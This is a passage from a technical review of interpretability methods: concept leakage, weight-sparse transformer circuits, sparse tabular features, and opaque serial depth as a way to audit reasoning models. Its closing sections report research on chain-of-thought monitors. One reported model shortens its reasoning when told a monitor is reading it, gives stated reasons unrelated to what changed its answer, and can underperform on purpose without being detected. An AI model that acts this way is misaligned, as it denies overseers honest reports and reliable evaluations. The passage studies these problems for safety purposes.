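To encourage sufficiency, designers can add a term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ to the training loss, which is the output error after all the concepts are replaced with their true values. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising this term maximises sufficiency if localisation holds and the head is flexible enough. There is no such proof for localisation, only the hypothesis that training tends to produce it because it makes the network simpler.

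The main test used CUB with only 22 concepts. A *hybrid* model passed the 22 concept values to the head along with 500 unlabelled activations. When trained with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, it identified the right species for 73.3% of images, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the extra activations. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and the hybrid model's accuracy rose when the researchers corrected its predicted concept values. When it was trained without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, such corrections hardly changed its accuracy.

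The missing concepts probably don't fully explain the 26-point gap. In Parisini and colleagues' experiments, a head that received the true values of 22 CUB concepts reached 83.6%. If the two selections of concepts are comparable, much of the independent model's error came from mispredicting its concepts, and the 500 activations helped by giving the model a second way to reach the answer.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared how the heads use the concepts. For each species, the five concepts with the largest weights were listed for the hybrid model's head and for the independent model's head. The two lists shared 4.3 concepts on average, compared with 4.5 for two independent models trained with different seeds. Espinosa Zarlenga concluded that the hybrid model uses concepts in much the same way as a model without leakage.

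This comparison is weaker than it looks because five hundred small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The weights are also hard to compare because nothing fixes the scale of an unlabelled activation. A better test would measure how much of each prediction comes from the labelled concepts and how much from the rest.

### Corrections that make predictions worse

In October 2026, researchers from both sides published *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), a joint study of what happens when people correct only some of the concepts. The team includes Espinosa Zarlenga and Banerji, who was a senior author on the paper with the leakage scores. The researchers prove that the two conditions for benign leakage don't guarantee that a correction helps.

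Their proof uses a concept $c$ and an unlabelled fact $u$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. With one choice of numbers, the output is $y = c + 3u$. The residual stores whether the *predicted* concept differs from the fact, $z = \hat c \oplus u$, and the head calculates

$$\hat c + 3(\hat c \oplus z).$$

The output is right when the predicted concept is right. If $c = 1$ and $u = 0$, the right output is 1. A model that wrongly predicts $\hat c = 0$ has $z = 0$, and the head gives 0, which is off by 1. If someone then corrects the concept to 1, $z$ stays at 0 and the head gives 1 + 3 = 4, which is off by 3. The correction increases the error because training matched the residual to the predicted concept, and $z$ still matches the wrong prediction.

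Replacing the 3 with a larger number can make the harm arbitrarily large. Localisation holds exactly here, and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely if the concept predictor makes few enough mistakes. A network is unlikely to learn precisely this arrangement, so the experiments matter more for practice.

Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on CUB with 80 different sets of 50 concepts. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders, and called an order harmful if the average loss at any point was higher than before any correction. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the loss on average, but 91.2% of the orders were harmful. This matters because a doctor or a birdwatcher will usually correct only two or three concepts.

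They therefore added another term to the training loss. It takes a random set $S$ of corrected concepts, corrects one more concept $i$, and penalises any increase in the loss:

$$\max\left(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\right).$$

This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, while output accuracy stayed near 78%. The largest increase in loss along an order fell from an average of 0.0054 to 0.0004. Both numbers are small, and an order counts as harmful however slight the increase, so the percentages overstate the problem for a typical image. But these figures are averages over many images, and a correction that helps on average can still spoil the prediction for one patient.

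Harm was also more common when the chosen concepts explained less of the output. Incomplete concepts are the main reason for allowing leakage, and they also make its side effects worse.

### What the two sides dispute

The two sides agree on most of the facts. Both accept that leakage is common, that incomplete concepts make it more likely, that removing it can greatly reduce accuracy, and that some leaky models respond badly to corrections. Parisini and colleagues even allow that a small amount of leakage may be acceptable in some uses.

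Parisini and colleagues conclude that a task is unsuitable for a concept-based model if the concepts are incomplete and nobody can supply more. They are especially wary of leakage in high-risk settings such as medicine. Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees, arguing that in this situation a model without leakage explains its predictions no better than one with leakage and is much less accurate.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as evidence. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that critics call leaky models uninterpretable without giving a testable definition of interpretability. He judges the models by how accurately they predict concepts and how well they respond to corrections. But alignment leakage shows that a concept embedding model can respond well to corrections for the wrong reason.

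The hybrid model is not fully transparent even on the permissive reading, because 500 of its intermediate variables have no stated meaning. An auditor can at least see which variables these are. If the head is linear, the auditor can also calculate how much of any score came from the named concepts and how much from the unlabelled activations. This is not possible when the same information is hidden inside a value called "fracture". A designer who accepts leakage should therefore keep it in separate, unlabelled variables, penalise extra information in the named ones, and report the split with each prediction.

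## Limiting what the hidden units of a neural network depend on

Concept labels help only when somebody can list the concepts before training. Nobody can do that for a model that predicts the next word, and even a lender may not know which combinations of facts matter. A designer can still limit how many quantities each hidden unit depends on, and try to describe the units afterwards. A unit that depends on two quantities is usually easier to describe than one that depends on two hundred, but the limit doesn't guarantee that the unit has a clear meaning.

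### FICO's limit on inputs

FICO uses such a limit in a patent-pending method called Interpretable Latent Features. According to FICO's *Deep Dive*, an article on the company's website, training minimises

$$\text{error} + \lambda \sum |w|,$$

where the sum covers the network's weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each unit of weight costs the same however small the weight already is, so training shrinks a weight to zero unless it reduces the error by enough to pay for itself.

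The designer also sets a maximum number of inputs for each hidden node. If a node still exceeds this limit after training, a new small network learns to reproduce the node's value from its inputs, under the same penalty. The procedure repeats for any node in the new network that has too many inputs.

Suppose the limit is two, and training leaves a node with four inputs: late payments $m$, recent credit applications $q$, open loans $k$ and the share of the credit limit in use $u$. (The figures are fictional.)

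$$h = \max(0,\; m + q + k + 5u - 4)$$

An applicant with one late payment, one recent application, two open loans and 80% of their limit in use has $h = 4$. The new network could reproduce this node exactly:

$$g_1 = m + q, \qquad g_2 = k + 5u, \qquad h = \max(0,\; g_1 + g_2 - 4).$$

For the same applicant, $g_1$ is 2, $g_2$ is 6 and $h$ is still 4. Every node now has two inputs, and a reader might call $g_1$ "recent trouble" and $g_2$ "current borrowing".

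But $g_1 = m + k$ and $g_2 = q + 5u$ would give the same $h$ for every applicant, at the same penalty, and both are hard to name. So the limit on inputs doesn't determine which intermediate variables the model will use. Also, $h$ still depends on four facts about the applicant, even though its node has only two inputs.

If no node needs replacing, a network with one hidden layer and a limit of two inputs per hidden unit is an additive model whose terms can be plotted as curves and heat maps. It is fully transparent in the strict sense, but a designer could have fitted such a model directly. FICO's method adds something new only when it feeds learned quantities into further learned steps, and each of those quantities then needs a name.

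FICO sells software that uses the method, and its article gives no accuracy figures. In the abstract *Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable*, Zoldi and Nalborski also limit how many hidden nodes can contribute to one decision. They suggest three or four, to match the number of reasons lenders usually give. The abstract has no results either, and there seems to be no independent test of either version. FICO also suggests adding the learned features to an ordinary scorecard. A lender could test that fairly easily by fitting the scorecard with and without them.

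### Setting most of a language model's weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied a much stricter limit to language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and forced nearly all of the weights to be zero, a constraint called *weight sparsity*.

After each training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The models started with all their connections and lost most of them gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

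Even a sparse model does many things at once, so Gao and colleagues looked for the *circuit* behind each behaviour, meaning the small part of the network that produces it. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they then pruned the model:

1. Every node gets an on/off switch. A node is a hidden unit or one of the channels through which a layer reads and writes information.
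2. If a node is off, its value stays fixed at its average over the training text.
3. Training adjusts the switches, but not the model's weights, to minimise the error on the task plus a penalty for every node that is on.
4. The circuit is the smallest set of nodes found that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

To see whether sparsity helped, the researchers compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python code equally well. On average, the sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's. The circuits also mattered to the full model, since its performance on a task collapsed when the researchers disabled only the nodes in that task's circuit.

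### How the model closes a string

The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It relies on an *attention head*, a component that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. The head compares a number called the query at the current token with a number called the key at each earlier token, and copies the "value" mainly from the tokens that match best. The circuit works as follows:

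1. At the opening quotation mark, an early layer computes two quantities. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotation marks. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first quantity as its key. The query is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second quantity as its value and copies it to the end of the string. A positive number makes the model write a double mark, and a negative number makes it write a single one.

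Within this task, both quantities have a clear meaning that anyone can check. Gao and colleagues also checked the circuit's nodes on the rest of the training text and found that only some kept exactly one meaning.

Another circuit determines whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a list. An attention head averages an "open bracket detector" over all the tokens so far, and a later head tests whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list. This average measures how common open brackets are in the text, although the researchers call it the "nesting depth". It is 0.05 for two open brackets among 40 tokens and also for one among 20.

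They predicted from this that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment made it mistake a flat list for a nested one. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. These results are better evidence than a plausible label, because the circuit was used to predict mistakes that nobody had built into the task.

However, these were favourable cases. Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits by hand for only three tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and each task took a researcher about a day.

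### What sparsity costs

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts code better, because there are more possible places for those weights. This suggests making models very large and very sparse, but Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run.

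This is partly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On one common chip, the circuits built for this perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the general-purpose circuits that can handle scattered weights. Better software would help, but the researchers expect sparse models of this kind will never be as efficient as dense ones.

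They also found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this is still a challenge. They hope to reach the ability of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, but consider it infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model this way.

It would take less compute to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to match an existing dense one, along with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal values at each layer. When they changed the quotation-mark value in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark instead of a double one. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

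The method in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) also avoids training from scratch. It removes attention connections from an existing model while preserving the original loss, which reduces the number of components involved in a behaviour. But it mainly changes which tokens the model attends to, so the hidden units can be as ambiguous as before.

### Whether the full model uses the circuit

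A small circuit that solves a task may not work the way the full model does. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, but several results suggested that pruning had created some of the circuits instead of finding them.

Drori tested pruning on a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. No model would have learned the nonsense rule from stories, so switching off the right nodes can evidently produce behaviour that the full model never had.

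Some nodes also changed meaning. One was negative for women's names in the pruned model but positive for men's names in the full model. A label based on the pruned model would be wrong for the full model, which is the one people use.

The clearest test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore choose the pronoun from the first name's gender, which is correct, or from the opposite of the second name's gender, which gives the same answer on those sentences. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts and tested the 77 successful circuits on sentences with two men or two women. The full model was right on 81% of these sentences, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong.

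This is a particularly misleading example of a label that fits only the common cases, because the label fits every case used to find it. An auditor should therefore test a circuit on inputs for which two plausible explanations predict different results, and compare the values of its nodes with those in the full model.

Drori's results show that the pruning is unreliable but not, as Drori points out, that sparse training is a mistake. They may also overstate the problem for the original work. Drori set disabled nodes to zero rather than to their average values, which gave smaller circuits but, as Drori later suspected, probably less faithful ones. With averages, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name had about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues had already warned that their circuits would fail stricter tests of faithfulness.

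### Describing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without choosing a task. They deleted a single weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short program that identifies those places. For example, deleting one weight in OpenAI's sparse model changes its predictions at the words "import" and "from".

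To test a description, they deleted the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the description applied, which had to undo at least 75% of the damage. Restoring the weight only where the description did *not* apply could undo no more than 25%. The description also couldn't apply to more than half of the text, because a description that applied everywhere would otherwise pass. The strictest version of the test repeated this on ten samples of new text.

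| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | Weights that reliably pass on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Nearly all the descriptions of the dense models failed on new text, so descriptions not tested on new text are worth very little. Descriptions of the sparse models held up much better, but even in the best sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description.

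That share could fall with better descriptions. Most of the programs only checked for particular words or their immediate neighbours, so they couldn't express ideas like "inside an unfinished string". The choice of language model also changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

A successful description identifies when a weight matters but does not explain what the weight computes. Such a description may still correct a label that is too coarse. One hidden unit in OpenAI's model appeared to detect numbers, but its nine incoming weights had separate descriptions, such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

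### Limiting active units instead of connections

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits how many hidden units can be active at once. The model, trained on children's stories, has five layers of 8,192 hidden units each, and only the eight strongest units in a layer can respond to a given token. Each unit can still take input from all 256 channels, so the design relies on competition between units to make them specialise.

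In a test of 100 units, a language model described each one and then used the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. One unit, for example, responds to the moral at the end of a story.

The researchers also found 11 units that were nearly enough for the model to continue "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat". For 14 of 15 other sentences, fewer than about 50 units were enough, with a median of 12. But they found these sets of units by setting all other units to zero, the method that Drori came to distrust, and each set explains only one sentence.

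This approach may scale better. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions and estimated that cutting the active units from 64 to 8 does not lower accuracy if the layers become about 2.3 times as wide. But the estimate comes from very small models, and nobody has shown that it holds for large ones.

### Labelling a tabular network with rules

Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, also limit what is active, but for tabular data. They train an ordinary neural network and then a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the network's last hidden layer as a list of features that are mostly zero. Every step after these features is linear, so multiplying the network's final layer $W$ by the autoencoder's decoder $M^T$ gives a single set of weights, $W' = WM^T$. Each prediction therefore depends on a weighted sum of the features.

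The table gives macro F1 scores, which average a measure of missed cases and false alarms over the possible outcomes. Higher is better.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab | XGBoost (boosted trees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.815 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| German credit | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.716 |
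| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 | 0.957 |
| Forest cover | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 |
| Gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.638 |
| Cars | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.974 |

XNNTab beat both interpretable models on six of the seven datasets and roughly tied with logistic regression on the seventh. XGBoost beat XNNTab on six, usually by about 0.02 or less but by 0.064 on forest cover. The comparison leaves out additive models, which are usually the strongest transparent alternatives on such data, so it doesn't show that a lender needs hidden features.

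The features start without names, and another algorithm searches for rules that describe them. For each feature, it takes the training cases with the highest values and looks for a rule that covers as many of them as possible and no other cases. On the income data, one rule is "female, aged 18 or under, working at most 24 hours a week".

This rule covers only 236 of the 978 people with high values for the feature. The other 742 are men, or older, or work longer hours, and we can't tell from the rule what they have in common with the first group. The feature might measure something like "barely started working", but it might equally combine several unrelated groups. Across the income features that Elhadri and colleagues list, the rules cover between 24% and 82% of high-value cases.

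The rule approximates the feature but doesn't fix its meaning. The prediction uses the feature's exact value, even when it is too low to count as high, while the rule gives only a yes or no. Some active features have no rule but still affect the prediction. Training with another seed could also produce different features, as often happens with sparse autoencoders.

Predictions can also depend on many features. The average is 3 per prediction on the spam data, 29 on the income data and 115 on the forest data. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the number of features limits interpretability, and that the rules are post-hoc and incomplete, but they also call the model "fully interpretable".

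A simple test would be to replace every feature with its rule, refit the final weights and measure the accuracy again. If the accuracy stayed about the same, the designer could discard the neural network and keep the rules, which depend only on the original inputs and feed directly into a sum. If the accuracy fell, the drop would show how much the model relied on things that the labels leave out. Elhadri and colleagues don't report such a test.

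### Localised architectures

All these methods work against a network's tendency to spread information across many units. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) proposes changing the hardware that makes this easy. Modern processors exchange huge amounts of data quickly, which favours densely connected networks. If communication between the parts of a machine were slow, designers would have to use fewer connections and make each part do more of the computation.

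They argue by analogy with additive models and decision trees, which they consider interpretable because these models rarely combine many inputs at once. They imagine a tree whose splits could use complicated functions of several inputs, with a penalty that grows with the number of inputs combined. Such a tree would combine inputs only when this improved the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty, but they expect it to be far too slow to train on current hardware.

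They then review other kinds of hardware, including analogue electronics, devices that compute with ions as nerve cells do, and machines built from moving molecules. The molecular machines seem most promising in theory because they would be expressive, efficient and easy to simulate, but nobody can build them yet. The proposal includes no experiment. The closest evidence it cites is Brain-Inspired Modular Training, which penalises long connections between units in an ordinary simulated network. This reportedly made small networks more modular and easier to interpret, with only a slight loss of performance.

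Seet and colleagues' main example of a capable machine with slow communication is the brain, which is notoriously hard to interpret. They attribute this to nerve cells computing functions that don't match the ones people use in mathematics. That may be right, but it weakens the case for making each part more expressive, since a part that does more is also harder to describe.

### Few connections and no describable function

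Even a very small unit can be hard to describe. An example is $h_2$ from the loan network without account age:

$$h = \max(0,\; 0.8m - 1.5u + 0.5).$$

The node is within FICO's limit of two inputs but is no easier to name than before. If it goes straight into the final sum, the lender can plot it as a heat map and doesn't need a name for it. If another learned step uses it, the reader has to understand what a value of 0.9 means there, and a plot of how the node computes that value may not help much.

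Gao and colleagues found a related problem in their sparse circuits. A label such as "inside a list" explains a unit only if the exact strength of the unit's activation doesn't matter. They tested this by allowing each unit only two values, one low and one high. Many circuits still worked, but others did not, because the activation strength of some units carried further information. Making the weights sparser generally made this problem worse, even though it made the circuits smaller.

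For complex tasks, they also found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions. They suspect that wider models might separate these concepts, but they also think it possible that capable language models do complex things in ways that no simple description fits. In that case, a designer could remove nearly all the connections and still be unable to say what the remaining ones compute.

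## Auditing language models that reason in text or in vectors

No large language model meets either reading of full transparency throughout. Every layer uses learned quantities from the layer before it, which the strict reading rules out. The permissive reading allows them only if each has a stated meaning. Even in weight-sparse transformers, which are tiny by current standards, most connections have no reliable description.

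An auditor can still ask for a partial version of the criterion, which requires any long piece of reasoning to pass through states that people can read but allows the short stretches of computation in between to stay opaque. When a language model works through a hard problem, it usually writes down its steps, and the later steps depend on what it has written.

### Reasoning in words and reasoning in vectors

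A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. To produce a token, it converts the text so far into vectors, runs them through all its layers (a *forward pass*) and computes a probability for every token on the list. A program then picks one token, adds it to the text and starts the next pass.

A model's *chain of thought* is the text it writes before its answer. Suppose someone asks how long it takes to solve 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The model might write "3 × 10 = 30", then "8 × 5 = 40", then "70". The "30" is an intermediate variable, but people agreed on its meaning before anyone trained the model.

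Later passes can also use vectors from earlier passes, but only in layers above the layer that computed them. In an ordinary model, a result from the last layer can get back to the first layer only as a token.

Writing tokens takes time, and picking a single token discards most of what the last layer computed. Some designs therefore feed the last layer's vector directly into the next pass, which researchers call *latent reasoning*. This saves tokens, but people can't read a vector of several thousand numbers as text.

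### Counting the steps that nobody can read

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a measure of how much reasoning a design could hide. They represent the whole computation as a graph of simple operations, each of which combines two numbers or applies a function to one. They mark the nodes that people can read, always including the model's inputs and outputs. The *opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest path between two readable nodes that doesn't pass through another readable node.

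They measure the longest path because a computer can do many operations side by side. For example, it can add a million numbers in 20 steps by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. But in a long plan, each step may need the result of the one before.

The loan network is small enough to count by hand:

| Operation | Steps |
|---|---|
| Multiply the inputs by their weights | 1 |
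| Add up the three or four terms in each hidden unit | 2 |
| Set negative values to zero, which gives $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 1 |
| Multiply $h_1$ by 1.5 and $h_2$ by −1 | 1 |
| Add up the three terms of the score | 2 |
| Apply the logistic function | 1 |

The depth is 8 if nobody can read $h_1$ or $h_2$, and 4 if people can read both, because every path then breaks in the middle. But the audit of this network found a meaning only for $h_1$. Marking only $h_1$ as readable leaves the depth at 8, because the path through $h_2$ is still as long. So being able to read one state doesn't help much if a parallel state is unreadable.

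The 8 is an upper bound. A more efficient circuit could multiply by 1.5 in the same operation that sets negative values to zero, and shortcuts like this reduce the total to 6. Nobody can check every equivalent circuit for a language model, so the published figures are upper bounds too. For Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted 4,490 steps by hand, while their program counted 5,728 in a few seconds. They also limit the size of the circuit, because an enormous lookup table could compute anything in very few steps.

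In an ordinary language model, the depth is that of a single forward pass, however long the chain of thought, because every token is a readable node. If the model instead takes 1,000 latent steps, the depth is about 1,000 times as large. If it can store vectors in a memory that persists between conversations, the depth has no limit.

All of this depends on which nodes count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that they have no precise definition. They suggest testing whether someone who sees only the node can answer questions about the model's reasoning, or considering what training optimised the node for. If training made the node imitate human writing, the model probably uses the node's words in roughly the same sense as people do, but this becomes less certain as training adds other incentives.

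### A rule that developers can apply before training

Researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research turned the second suggestion into a rule. According to Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a node counts as readable only if it meets these conditions:

- The model started out by learning to imitate material that people understand at that node. This can be text, code or images.
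- The node outputs only tokens that got their meaning from this training. Raw vectors, invented tokens and blends of several tokens don't count.
- Nobody has changed the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, for example by training it to encode its internal vectors as text and decode them again.
- Training doesn't treat the node's output as a continuous quantity and adjust it in small steps to suit the layers that follow. Rewarding the model for a good final answer is allowed.

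A developer can check these conditions before training, from the design, the training plan and the intended use. Sheffield and colleagues want a measure available at that stage because it can influence which model developers train. Testing whether people can follow a model's reasoning requires a finished model, and the result depends on the tasks the testers choose.

For a standard model, they estimate the depth as

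$$L \times \left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\right),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the length of the internal vectors, $S$ the length of the text in tokens, and $\lceil\;\rceil$ means rounding up. A model with 60 layers, vectors of length 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60 steps, but 1,000 latent steps would raise the depth to 4.9 million. Among open models that reason in text, they found none above 17,000.

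The rule is stricter than the first definition in that a vector doesn't count as readable even if it is successfully interpreted after training. But it is very lenient about tokens, which still count as readable if later training turns the chain of thought into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this drawback in order to settle the question early, and recommend reporting the depth alongside direct tests.

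### The audit of DiffusionGemma

The two approaches lead to different conclusions about DiffusionGemma, the model that Engels and colleagues audited. Rather than writing from left to right, it starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and revises the whole canvas, usually 12 to 16 times and at most 48.

Between revisions, the model passes on the tokens and a vector for each position. Each vector is an average of the vectors for all the tokens on the list, weighted by their current probabilities. If the model gives "nine" a probability of 60% and "eight" 40%, the canvas shows at most one of these words, but the vector combines the vectors for both.

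| Model | States between revisions | Depth (upper bound) | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, matching model that writes one token at a time | none | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma | unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma | readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |

(The largest figure assumes all 48 revisions. With the usual number, it would be about a third as large.)

Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors could count as readable by removing most of the information from them. At every revision, they kept only the most probable tokens in each average and gave all the others the same tiny weight. The model scored as high as before on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks when they kept the top eight tokens, or every token with a probability above 3%. The 3% cutoff keeps at most 33 tokens per position.

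This is better evidence than a plausible label, because it shows that the model can do the tasks without the rest of the vector. But the scores are averages, and Engels and colleagues don't know whether the restricted model fails on particular kinds of problem.

The remaining tokens could still have been a private code, so the researchers ran the model on 800 real user prompts and compared the tokens it kept with its final text. They counted a token as interpretable if it matched any final token within ten positions of its own, or if it was among the 50 tokens most similar to one of those final tokens. With the 3% cutoff, more than 85% of the tokens qualified even at the first revisions. So the vectors mostly contained guesses about the final text.

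With the top-eight rule, many tokens failed the test, especially late in the process. By then the model often assigns nearly all the probability to one token. The other seven are probably noise, though Engels and colleagues couldn't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning.

The test is fairly easy to pass. With 21 positions and 50 similar tokens for each, about a thousand tokens can count as interpretable at any one position, and common words or commas will often match by chance. A useful baseline would be how often randomly chosen tokens pass. A token that matches the final text could also carry other information, as a leaking concept value does.

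Engels and colleagues conclude that the vectors are largely interpretable, which would justify the lower figure of 23,571. Under Redwood's rule, DiffusionGemma has a high depth, because a blend of tokens is not something the model learned from human text. Both conclusions are reasonable, because the audit provides evidence about one finished model, while the rule is meant for models that nobody has trained yet. Engels and colleagues say that different training could make the vectors much harder to read. Sheffield and colleagues consider the audit worthwhile but expect such methods to work less well on larger models.

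### What the audit left unexplained

An audit has variable transparency if the model's states are readable, but a reader also needs algorithmic transparency to know how one state led to the next. Algorithmic transparency is harder to achieve for DiffusionGemma because every token can change at every revision.

For instance, the researchers asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to answer before giving its reasons. It first wrote 9, which would be right if 400 counted, then filled in the reasoning below and changed the 9 to 8. Someone who saw only the finished text would assume that the model wrote the 8 before the reasoning.

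In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence but replace a final digit 3 with the word "Gold". It sometimes wrote the 3 and used it to work out the next numbers before replacing it. The 3 doesn't appear in the finished text, so an auditor has to read the intermediate states to find it.

Engels and colleagues don't know how often such things happen or what triggers them. They also saw the model hold two versions of a sentence at once, one with a single-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer, before settling on the first. They found no convincing case in which the two versions had very different meanings, but the design allows such cases.

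They then gave DiffusionGemma's output text to a second model, the *monitor*, and tested whether it could detect facts about the reasoning, such as whether a hint had influenced the answer. The monitor did about as well as it did with Gemma 4. However, these answers were several canvases long, and DiffusionGemma writes canvases in order. The monitor might do worse on reasoning that fits into a single canvas. Giving it the intermediate tokens as well would take more compute.

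### How often latent steps matter

DiffusionGemma still produces words at every revision. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied models that produce no words until they answer. They trained two small language models with two methods, Coconut and CODI, which replace written reasoning steps with six vectors.

They first stopped the reasoning early to see whether the answer changed. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models that reasoned in vectors hardly ever needed any of their six latent steps to reach the same answer, whereas models that reasoned in text needed 47% to 98% of their written steps. Earlier researchers suggested that Coconut solves such puzzles by using the vectors to search many paths at once. Such a search seems unlikely to explain Coconut's accuracy if it does equally well without the vectors.

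On arithmetic problems, the latent steps did affect the answers. But when Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer immediately, after written reasoning, or after latent steps, the latent steps raised accuracy by at most 6 percentage points over answering immediately. In two of the four models, they lowered it slightly. Written reasoning was more accurate than latent reasoning in all four, by 4 to 29 points.

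To read the arithmetic vectors, they listed the ten tokens closest to each one and searched these lists for a known correct solution. For the puzzle problem above, "30" came first on one list, "40" on a later one and "70" on another. Depending on the model, they found a complete solution in 65% to 93% of cases where the answer was right and 24% to 36% of cases where it was wrong. Solutions taken from other problems turned up in only 2% to 8% of cases, so the lists rarely matched a solution by chance.

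The higher range counts numbers from the question as part of the solution. Without them, the figure drops to 65% for the best model and to between 8% and 17% for the other three, which mostly stored results rather than the numbers used to compute them.

Finding a solution in the vectors doesn't prove that the model used it, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge, so they also changed numbers in the question. If someone solves 5 crosswords instead of 3, a vector that stands for the crossword time should change from 30 to 50. In the best model, they confirmed a full chain of steps this way for 67% of correct answers when each step had to pass three such tests, and for 93% when each had to pass only one. This shows that the vectors change with the question as expected, but not that the final answer depends on them.

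Both training methods used written solutions, which may be why the vectors are so easy to read. A model that learned to reason in vectors from the start might be much harder to read.

### When readable text leaves out the reason

The most serious objection to the partial criterion is that text can be readable without describing the computation that produced the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it describes that computation, and *monitorable* if a reader can use it to detect what matters, such as cheating on a task. An unfaithful chain of thought can still be useful to a monitor because it may contain clues.

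OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains evidence of both problems. In one health test, a change to the input shifted Astra's answers, but the reason in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to the change. However, Astra's final answers to these questions mentioned the change more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a monitor that read only the answers did better on Astra than on Sol.

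OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's overall, mainly because it is shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. On most tests the difference disappears when the two models' chains are equally long, but it remains on the health test and one other. Just telling Astra that a monitor is reading its chain of thought can shorten it.

Astra can also do more than GPT-5.5 without a chain of thought. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* describes tests of this ability on 37 benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten, while GPT-5.5 had reached the top on four. Low opaque serial depth doesn't prevent this, because it limits only reasoning that needs many sequential steps. Deciding to do badly on a test may take very few steps, and OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, could do badly on purpose without being detected.

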